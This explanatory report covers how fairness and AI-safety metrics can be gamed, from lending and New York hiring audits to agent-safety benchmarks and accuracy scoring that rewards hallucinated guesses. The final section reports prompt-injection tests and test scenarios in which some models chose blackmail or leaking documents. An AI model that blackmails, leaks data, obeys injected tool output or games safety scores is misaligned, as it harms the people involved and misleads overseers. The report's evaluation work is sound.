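An algorithm that maximises accuracy under a parity constraint tends to do this. Changing a borderline decision reduces accuracy only slightly, and both groups have borderline cases, so changing a few in each usually loses less accuracy than making all the changes in one. The bank could reach 0.8 with five extra approvals in group B and four extra rejections in group A. If it chose the cases it was least sure about, this might well lose less accuracy than eight extra approvals in group B. But four people would lose their loans, and group B would get three fewer than it could have had.

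Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the gap closed partly because the disadvantaged group's rate rose and partly because the other group's rate fell. The fall alone doesn't prove levelling down, since it might have been necessary, but a further experiment on a standard income dataset suggests that it wasn't. In that experiment, the researchers raised the rate of favourable predictions for women to the level that ordinary demographic parity had produced, without lowering the rate for men. A developer could easily miss a fall in one group's rate, because fairness reports tend to give only the gap and not each group's rate. The results were worse in computer vision, where most fairness methods narrowed the gap by lowering the average detection rate in every group, according to a study by Zietlow and colleagues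 that the paper cites.

In 2022, Meta settled with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in the delivery of housing ads and agreed to limit an ad's "variance", roughly the share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the ad's audience to match the eligible one. For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) bought 36 pairs of otherwise identical ads, with Meta's correction active for one ad in each pair. In all 18 pairs that tested race, variance fell from above 10% to below 10%. But across all 36 pairs, the corrected ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.02%. For a hair product whose ads would normally go mostly to Black women, both groups saw less of the ad in four of six comparisons.

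The settlement's formula also counts impressions rather than people. An ad would be perfectly balanced by this measure if 100 men each saw it once and one woman saw it 100 times.

The trial was small, at $20 per ad, and the finding that both groups lost reach rests on a single product. Imana and colleagues also had to estimate the eligible audience from ads that Meta had already corrected, which probably makes Meta's compliance look better than it was but doesn't explain the loss of reach. Fairness didn't require that loss. When the researchers split the same budget equally between Black men, Black women, white men and white women, they generally reached more people of each race and sex than Meta's correction did.

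### Subgroups hidden by an average

Suppose each group in the lending example consists of 500 men and 500 women, and the bank, now at a ratio of 0.8, distributes its approvals like this:

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 160 | 400 | 560 |
| Group B | 344 | 104 | 448 |
| Both groups | 504 | 504 | 1,008 |

The bank approves men and women at the same rate, and its approval rate for group B just meets the four-fifths rule. But it approves 80% of the women in group A and 21% of the women in group B. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns et al., 2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts that look fair but favour one party.

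An algorithm can satisfy a fairness measure while remaining unfair, even if nobody intends it. If race and sex are each divided into two groups and a separate fairness constraint applies to each, the algorithm can treat the four combined groups in any way that meets both constraints. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports experiments from 2019 in which common fairness methods frequently satisfied the constraint for each listed group while substantially violating it for combinations of groups.

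The same thing can happen with characteristics that no law protects, such as where people live. Decisions can be independent of race in the country as a whole and still depend on race within each state, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. *Can We Trust Fair-AI?* (Ruggieri, Alvarez and colleagues, 2023) calls this Yule's effect, after the statistician who described it in 1903.

Their test used US census data and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. For each racial group, they compared the share of high earners the model correctly identified with the share in the whole population. They then applied the method of Hardt and colleagues, using one cut-off per racial group for the entire country. The average size of the gap fell from 0.258 to 0.119, but results in some states got worse. In Connecticut, Asian people went from favoured to disfavoured, and in Alaska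 their disadvantage grew. In Idaho, people in the "other races" category went from far below average to far above it. Accuracy fell by as much as 10% in some states. Several of these groups are small, so chance probably accounts for part of the swings, but a national figure would not have shown any of them.

*Fair Enough?* (2023), a paper on the limits of fairness requirements, points out that a finding of no discrimination at one level of grouping permits no conclusion about finer levels, so a clean result does not rule out large problems there.

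### Harm that comes later

The measures so far describe a single round of decisions. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines how decisions affect people afterwards, using a model with one round of feedback. In that model, common fairness criteria do not in general improve a group's situation over time, and they can cause harm where a decision-maker with no fairness constraint would not have.

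The reason is easiest to see in a version of their lending model from Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*. Repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score, and defaulting takes off 150. For someone who repays with probability p, the average effect of a loan is

75p − 150(1 − p)

This is negative whenever p is below two-thirds. The eight people in group B whom the bank approves at random have a p of about one in seven, so on average each would lose about 118 points. But a milder relaxation could help. If a default costs the bank five times what a repaid loan earns, the bank will lend only when p is at least five-sixths. Applicants with a p between two-thirds and five-sixths would on average improve their scores if they got a loan, but the bank doesn't want to lend to them. Liu and colleagues also found that a natural form of measurement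 error widens the range of cases in which fairness criteria help, so their result is not a general argument against fairness criteria.

Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants from US credit data and scored each lending policy on the population it would create. Each refusal lowered the applicant's credit score by 50 points. When fairness meant lowering the rejection rate of the worst-off group, any policy that gave fairness less than about 19% of the weight could be replaced by a fairer one that was at least as good for both the lender and that group, and better for one of them. At that weight, the cut-off for Black applicants fell from 655 to about 580, while the cut-off for white applicants stayed the same.

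When fairness meant equal rejection rates, the result reversed. The algorithm also raised the cut-off for white applicants, from around 600 to as high as 700, and the lender did best by ignoring fairness. White applicants made up 88% of the data, so the business lost by raising their cut-off outweighed the gain from Black borrowers who had improved their scores.

In an extreme version of the simulation, scores could never rise, and they fell only after a default. Lending to more Black applicants who would probably default then improved the lender's accuracy in the next round, because their scores collapsed and the lender could correctly reject them. Someone who tracked only accuracy and fairness would have seen accuracy improve and fairness get no worse, and would have missed that the borrowers were becoming less able to repay. These results come from simple models of how scores change, which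 a real lender would have to check against its own borrowers.

### What better constraints cost

Many of these failures come from requiring only a small gap between groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum rate constraints, which require each group to have at least a certain selection rate or true positive rate. Lowering the better-off group's rate then does nothing to meet the requirement. However, models that reach a given level of equality this way are typically less accurate than models under an ordinary parity constraint. In cancer screening, this approach also leads to more false alarms, which cost money to follow up. Someone must also decide how high the minimum should be, since it can't be derived mathematically.

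How well a minimum works depends heavily on which rate it applies to. A minimum selection rate of 44.8% would stop the bank from cutting loans in group A, but the bank could still meet it in group B by approving eight more people at random. A minimum true positive rate of 82% is much harder to fake. To reach eight more repayers in group B by chance, the bank would have to approve about 56 more people, 48 of whom would default, so it would have a strong financial reason to improve its predictions instead. However, the true positive rate is one of the rates that the bank can only estimate.

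Setting a minimum on the total amount handed out can also prevent levelling down. In a simulated ad market, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that a fairness constraint could leave users worse off without helping anyone. Requiring the platform to deliver as many impressions as before prevented this and shifted the burden from users to the platform. Women then gained, although men still lost something.

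To make models fairer to subgroups, Kearns and colleagues proposed a contest between two algorithms. One trains a model, and the other searches for the subgroup that the model treats worst, which the first then takes into account as it continues training. The search can take a lot of computation. A subgroup with an unusual approval rate is in effect a rule for predicting who gets approved, and they proved that finding such subgroups is as hard as a learning problem with no known efficient solution in the worst case. In practice, ordinary machine-learning methods usually work for the search.

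Small group sizes are probably the harder problem. Nine racial categories and 51 states already make 459 groups, and adding sex makes 918, many of them with too few people for a reliable rate. Ruggieri and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the states into five clusters with similar racial make-up and correcting each cluster separately. The average gap fell a little further, from 0.119 to 0.105, with less loss of accuracy. But dividing people more finely can also hide a disadvantage. If a group has worse access to education, comparing only people with equal education leaves out the part of the disadvantage that comes from schooling. Whoever chooses the categories therefore has some influence over the result, which matters when a company audits itself.

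To prevent delayed harm, a constraint has to apply to the later outcome itself. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a method that accepts a model only if its estimated effect on people's later situation meets a chosen standard. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) surveys other proposals, which estimate the delayed effect from what later happened to people and use that estimate in training. With either approach, a lender has to wait for outcomes and needs data on what different decisions would have led to. It must also choose a number to represent people's later situation. If it chooses the credit score, it has a new proxy to optimise, and a borrower's score can rise without the borrower being better off.

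## How do organisations pass fairness tests by choosing what to report?

A company can pass a fairness test without changing its system. The bank in the lending example started with a model that failed demographic parity and predictive parity but passed equalized odds and equal accuracy. It could have published only the two passes, and every figure in its report would have been correct. Later, when it was approving very few women in group B, it could have reported approval rates by sex and by group separately, which both looked fine, and left out the rates for sex and group combined.

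*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) gave this practice its name and describes two forms of it. Inter-metric fairness hacking means trying several measures on one attribute, such as race, and reporting the one with the most convenient result. Intra-metric fairness hacking means keeping to one measure but choosing which attributes to include.

The term is modelled on p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different variables and statistical methods until a result is statistically significant, and then publishes that result. A researcher who p-hacks wants to find an effect, but with fairness the desired result depends on who is testing. A company usually hopes to find no gap between groups, while someone who wants to discredit the company may hope to find one.

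### The arithmetic of many tests

Suppose an unfair model has a 20% chance of passing any one fairness test by luck. If a company runs ten independent tests, the chance that the model passes at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Real fairness measures are correlated, because most use the same counts of correct and incorrect decisions, so the true figure is lower. It would be 49% if the ten tests were equivalent to three independent ones, and 20% if they always agreed.

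An accuser can also make a fair model look biased by testing many attributes. At the usual 5% significance level, about one in twenty attributes with no real gap will still appear to have one, so someone who tests 134 such attributes should expect about seven false alarms. Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people with 1,000 randomly assigned attributes and a model that was equally accurate for everyone, and some attributes still showed a gap by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, so 134 tests would lower it from 5% to about 0.04%.

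### A demonstration on medical data

Meding and Hagendorff also trained a model on a US survey of medical spending. It predicted how much healthcare people use with 86.4% accuracy. Of the twelve fairness measures they used to compare racial groups, four indicated a bias against white people and eight a bias against Black people. For widowed people, two measures indicated a bias in one direction and ten in the other. These counts don't separate large gaps from small ones, but they show how easily either side of a dispute could find a measure that supports its case.

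The survey had 134 yes-or-no attributes, including race. For three of the measures, Meding and Hagendorff calculated a confidence interval for the racial gap, the range of true gaps consistent with the data. They calculated it once as if race were the only attribute tested, and once with a Bonferroni correction for all 134.

| What the measure compares | Gap, in percentage points | Interval for race alone | Interval corrected for 134 attributes |
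|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rates | 12.1 | 0.3 to 23.8 | −9.3 to 33.4 |
| Error rates | 6.4 | 2.7 to 10.1 | −0.4 to 13.1 |
| Selection rates | 8.4 | 5.0 to 11.8 | 2.2 to 14.6 |

All three gaps are statistically significant when race is the only attribute. After the correction, two of the intervals include zero, so only the gap in selection rates remains significant.

The correction that Meding and Hagendorff present as a protection against fairness hacking reduces false alarms, but it can also help a company hide a real gap. A company concerned about its results for race could test 133 irrelevant attributes as well, correct for all of them, and truthfully report no significant racial difference in true positive rates. The corrected interval reaches 33.4 points, so the data would still be compatible with a very large gap. Whether the correction is appropriate depends on which attributes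 the company planned to test before it saw the results. Their advice to fix the list of attributes in advance and, ideally, register it publicly is therefore more useful than the correction itself.

Choosing among measures is harder to prevent, because no statistical correction applies. In another simulation, Meding and Hagendorff made the model 70 percentage points more accurate for one group than for the other. Three of the twelve measures still showed no bias, including demographic parity, which does not measure accuracy.

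Publishing every measure would prevent selective reporting, but the results would often contradict each other. Meding and Hagendorff would rather developers choose a measure beforehand and justify it on ethical grounds, though they admit that remedies for this form of hacking are still at an early stage. They don't treat every disagreement over measures as hacking. In the dispute over COMPAS, for example, the developer and its critics relied on different measures, and Meding and Hagendorff accuse neither of bad faith.

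### New York City's Local Law 144

A regulator can take away the choice of measure by prescribing one, as New York City did for hiring software. Its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and made the city the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) and the rules that implement it, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must

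- have an independent auditor test the tool no more than a year before using it
- publish a summary of the results on its website
- notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days in advance.

The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, for each of seven racial and ethnic categories, and for each combination of the two. An employer therefore can't hide a disadvantaged subgroup behind two acceptable averages, as the bank could. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool that scores candidates for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.82 for women, 0.65 for Asian candidates and 0.33 for Asian women.

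However, Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.33 can publish it and keep using the tool without breaking that law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so a low published ratio can help someone who wants to sue.

### What the ratio leaves out

As with the bank's loans, the impact ratio does not measure whether the right people were selected. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) raise this objection in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They also understand why the city chose the ratio, since auditors can calculate it without knowing who would have done the job well. Both work for Eticas, a company that sells bias audits, so they have a financial interest in broader requirements.

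The ratio also reflects only whom the tool ranked highly, not whom a manager then interviewed or hired. The law covers only race, ethnicity and sex, so an audit can leave out age and disability.

Auditors may exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish the exemption. That would reveal the missing ratios, but many would be based on too few people to be reliable. The culture-fit example includes four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, so a different score for one of them could change the group's rate by 25 percentage points.

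Missing data is a bigger problem. Applicants often don't state their race or sex, and auditors aren't allowed to infer it, so the calculation leaves these people out. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 audits published up to November 2024, and 83% of them lacked this information for some applicants. In several, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest.

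In another of the city's worked examples, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, the most-selected group, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. The audit leaves out 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. If just 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool had rejected, the true ratio would be below 0.8. If all 250 were, it would be 0.51. Gerchick and colleagues did the same calculation for the real audits that gave the necessary figures. In the worst case, with all the missing applicants in one group, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the share fell to 28%.

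Employers and auditors can also choose which data an audit uses. An employer can rely on an audit that pools data from several employers if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. But employers set different cut-offs, so a pooled ratio may be a poor measure of any one employer's results. If there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that took applicants' scores from a random number generator, and others whose test data produced equal selection rates for every group. Such audits provide no information about how the tool treats real applicants.

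Auditors also depend on the companies they audit for data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators examine a small random sample of audited systems in depth to discourage false reporting. Limited access also restricts what an audit can certify, so Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should at least be able to run their own test cases through a system.

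### A measure that looks only at the median

Many hiring tools give each candidate a score instead of a yes or no. For these tools, the city's rules replace the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of all candidates. The impact ratio then compares these shares.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, who work for the audit company Holistic AI, object in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this tests only one cut-off, at which half of all candidates succeed. An employer with many applicants may interview far fewer than half. In one of their examples, two groups have bell-shaped score distributions with the same average, 50, but different standard deviations, 6 and 14. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. If the employer interviews only candidates who score above 60, it selects about 5% of the first group and 24%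 of the second, and the ratio is 0.2. A cut-off of 40 would favour the first group instead.

Filippi and colleagues then looked at a real recruitment company that had scored about 77,000 candidates from 0 to 100 with ten models and used 50 as its cut-off. They checked each model for sex and for ethnicity, which made 20 comparisons. In four, the city's measure and the ratio at the company's cut-off fell on different sides of 0.8 for at least one group. In three of those, the city's measure was above 0.8 for a group whose ratio at the cut-off was below it. The data come from one company, but the case was fairly favourable to the city's measure, because a cut-off in the middle of the scale should often be close to the median.

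They propose two replacements: the average impact ratio over all possible cut-offs, and the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Both measures would catch the example with unequal spreads, but they give weight to cut-offs that no employer uses, unless the auditor knows roughly how many candidates will succeed. When an employer has a fixed cut-off, the ratio at that cut-off is simpler and more relevant.

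### Why so few audits are public

Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, for up to half an hour each. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

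These figures suggest widespread violations but don't prove them, because the law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can use the same software and only one may need an audit. Since employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation or lawful. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

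It helps to keep gaming apart from breaking the law, because an employer can do either without the other.

| What the employer does | Does it make the published results look fairer than they are? | Does it break Local Law 144? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the tool slightly less weight than another criterion and skips the audit | Possibly, if it expects a bad result | No |
| Publishes an audit based on invented applicants with equal selection rates | Yes | Not if it had too little real data and explains how it made the test data |
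| Gets a poor result, hides it and keeps using the tool | Yes | Yes |
| Never looks into the law and uses the tool without an audit | Not deliberately, and the result might have been good | Yes |

There is some evidence that employers hide poor results. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covers and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool in the city. Employers have a plausible motive for hiding poor results, since a discrimination suit can cost far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

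Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits in their larger sample. Much of the difference from Wright and colleagues' figures comes from counting audits instead of ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios, three of which equal 1 by definition because they belong to the most-selected groups. If each of the other 20 independently had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, the rate implied by Wright and colleagues' figures, about 38% of audits would have at least one low ratio. A low ratio somewhere in an audit is therefore weak evidence of discrimination, for the same reason that passing one test out of ten is weak evidence of fairness.

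Weak enforcement is a separate problem, and the evidence for it is more direct. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same set. Enforcement depends on complaints, but when the staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, 75% never reached the department.

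The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that since January 2026 the department has opened investigations on its own initiative and issued the first fines under the law, but it names no employer that paid one. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (WilmerHale, 2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. Better enforcement should lead to more published audits, but it won't make the published ratios more informative unless the city also tightens the rules on missing and invented data.

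### The legal standing of the impact ratio

Federal agencies used an impact ratio below 0.8 as a rule of thumb for where to look for discrimination, but it was never proof under US law. The ratio mattered because an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a group even if nobody intended it. The federal government has been retreating from this doctrine, called disparate-impact liability, since 2025.

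That year, Executive Order 14281 made it policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC also decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact, including the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, was unconstitutional. The Justice Department said these guidelines had pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination. In December, the EEOC approved the final rule rescinding them, according to SHRM.

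None of this repealed the underlying statute, and Crowell & Moring note that the opinion doesn't have the force of law. Mills reports that in September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states declared the doctrine valid and enforceable. Local Law 144 also remains in force, because the city wrote the formula for the impact ratio into its own rules. But the law takes its racial and ethnic categories from the federal workforce report. WGAU reported in December that the EEOC had voted to stop requiring that report, so the city may need to define the categories itself.

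The federal retreat could make employers less likely to hide a low ratio. They now have less to fear from federal investigators if they publish it, though private plaintiffs and state officials can still use the figure. But the retreat could also make employers less likely to find out why the ratio is low and fix the tool.

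## Can a language model score well on a trust benchmark without being trustworthy?

Under New York's hiring law, employers can influence the published figures by choosing what to test and what to post. A language model's trust score can mislead even if its developer reports everything honestly, because the scoring rule may give points for something other than the property in the benchmark's name. Readers can check for this by working out which behaviour would score highest and asking whether anyone who wanted a trustworthy model would want that behaviour.

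### A safety test that rewards a constant answer

R-Judge is a safety benchmark for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. The model being tested reads records of what agents did and judges whether each one is safe or unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited R-Judge and three other agent-safety benchmarks in *Safety, or Just Capability?*

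R-Judge's headline score is F1, which combines two rates. Recall is the share of unsafe records that the model calls unsafe. Precision is the share of the records it calls unsafe that really are. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is simply the share of all records that are unsafe, which we can call p. Then

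F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

R-Judge has 571 records, of which 301 are unsafe (p = 0.527), so labeling every record unsafe scores 0.690. Five of the 21 real models with usable results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Labeling every record unsafe would score 0.95 if 90% of the records were unsafe and 0.18 if 10% were.

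F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records and about 55% of the unsafe ones, and its F1 was 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, recognised only 4% of the safe records because it labelled almost everything unsafe, but its error rates also imply an F1 of about 0.70.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe records a model recognises and the share of safe records it recognises. It clearly separates these two models, at 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama. Always answering "unsafe" scores (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5, and so does always answering "safe". Any model that ignores the records scores 0.5 on average, because if it randomly answers "unsafe" a fraction q of the time, it recognises a share q of the unsafe records and 1 − q of the safe ones.

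Statisticians have known about this property of F1 for years, and Wang and colleagues don't suggest that anyone exploited it here. So far, the score is just a poor proxy. But if R-Judge became a target, the developer of a weak model could raise its score just by making it raise the alarm more often, even though a monitor that always raises the alarm is useless.

Two other benchmarks in the audit also have gaps. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared directly, possibly in part because it was too weak to finish the tasks. InjecAgent tests whether instructions hidden in a tool's output can hijack an agent, and its score leaves out invalid responses. Llama-3.1-8B gave a valid response in only 116 of 300 tests and resisted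 the attack in 32% of those. Over all 300 tests, its score would be 12% if every invalid response counted as a failure and 74% if every one counted as a success.

Scores that only count passes and failures also ignore how common and how serious each failure is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks it reviewed rely on such scores, and that only 36 distinguish levels of severity. For example, Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a large collection of real conversations, self-harm made up 0.05% of requests and sexual content 5.9%. Multiplying each share by the rate of non-refusal gives about one self-harm failure per 90,000 requests of all kinds and one sexual content failure per 110. Self-harm failures may well be more serious, but an average refusal rate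 accounts for neither severity nor frequency.

### Safety scores that follow capability

A trust score can also rise mainly because a model is more capable in general, which is known as capability confounding. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this happens. Their title is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. The method has three steps:

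1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover mathematics, medical exams and common sense among other things, and rescale each benchmark to have the same average and spread.
2. Calculate the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differ most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it serves as its capability score.
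3. Rank the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the order is identical, 0 if there is no relationship and −1 if the order is reversed.

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure ranks models much as another capability test would. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.4 as low. In this selection of their results, a higher score always means a safer model:

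| Intended property | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Resistance to deliberately tricky text | ANLI | 0.82 |
| Avoidance of common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Absence of social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Resistance to prompts written to get round refusals | Human jailbreaks | −0.31 |
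| Ethical behaviour in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not just agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that scores on around half of safety benchmarks correlate closely with capability. That share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. For instance, they included GPQA and QuALITY even though GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions and QuALITY is a reading test, because researchers use both in experiments on supervising very capable AI.

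Their results on calibration show how a score's formula can make it depend partly on capability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time but always gives 100% confidence is overconfident, but it gets a better score of 0.05. This happens because the Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. Across the chat models, rankings on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with rankings on accuracy. For a measure that keeps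 only the calibration error, the correlation was 0.20.

The choice of test questions can have the same effect. BBQ, the bias benchmark with the passage about Maria and John, also includes versions of its passages that state the answer. Scores on those versions correlated with capability at 0.77, compared with −0.37 for scores on the ambiguous versions. BBQ's designers included the versions with answers for comparison, but Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety metric.

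Wang and colleagues repeated this kind of analysis on models released in 2024 and 2025, using two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, to measure capability. R-Judge's correlation with MMLU depended on the scoring formula. It was 0.76 for F1 and 0.71 for balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records recognised. All three figures come from the same answers, so a claim about whether a benchmark is confounded means little without the scoring method.

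They also warn against drawing conclusions from a few models. Seven models seemed to show a trade-off, since those that recognised more safe records on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about what chance would produce if the two rankings were unrelated. Similarly, the correlation between MMLU scores and the share of safe records recognised fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20.

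*Safetywashing* used 26 models, which is enough to establish its strong correlations but not its weak ones. By a standard approximation, the true correlation for TruthfulQA, reported as 0.81, is probably between about 0.6 and 0.9, while the 0.29 reported for CrowS-Pairs is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.1 to 0.6. The real uncertainty is larger, because several models come from the same company and resemble each other.

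### What a high correlation leaves open

A safety score can be accurate even if it correlates with capability. A model that knows more should repeat fewer misconceptions, so TruthfulQA could measure truthfulness fairly and still rank models much as a knowledge test does. Someone who only wants a truthful model has no reason to care whether the truthfulness came from safety research or more computing power.

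Ren and colleagues accept that a benchmark can be valid even if its scores rise with capability. In that case, they write, the property will probably improve as models do, and safety researchers should work on something else. They mainly object to a company crediting its safety work for a higher TruthfulQA score that a larger model would have achieved anyway. Improvement in one property also doesn't make a model safer overall, because the same growth in capability brings more knowledge that is useful for weapons.

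However, the correlation would look the same if the benchmark measured only capability. To tell the difference, researchers have to compare models of similar capability and see whether the safety score still predicts how they behave elsewhere. Wang and colleagues did this by adjusting for the two knowledge tests, and found that AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with safety on a separate set of harmful requests, which used known tricks to get round refusals. This is encouraging, but both tests measure willingness to help with harm, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of safety. R-Judge and InjecAgent showed no clear relationship with the same outcome, but with only about 20 models, the study could have missed a moderate one.

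The audit also shows that capability explains only part of how models behave. In fictional scenarios that gave models a reason to blackmail someone or leak documents, o3-mini avoided both in 99% of its decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. All three had similar scores on the knowledge tests.

A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that gave random scores would have a correlation of about zero. They recommend that designers look for safety properties that don't correlate with capability, but anyone rewarded for a low correlation could get one by making the test noisier.

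### Tests that reward guessing

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this persists partly because most benchmarks reward guessing. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model's best guess has a probability c of being right, the expected score for guessing is

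c × 1 + (1 − c) × 0 = c

The score for admitting ignorance is 0, so guessing is better however small c is. It pays even for a stranger's birthday, where c is about 1 in 365. If a wrong answer instead costs L points, the expected score for guessing is

c − (1 − c) × L

This is above zero only if c is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, a model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%.

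Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. For the other 40, one responds "I don't know", and the other guesses and gets four right.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Guessing model | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | 28 | −44 |

Two OpenAI models showed a similar pattern on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

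In 2025, Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but perhaps less than for a fair answer containing a falsehood. A separate hallucination test does little to change the incentive if all the other tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues therefore want existing benchmarks to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in each question so that a model can adjust to it. The right penalty depends on the situation, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit.

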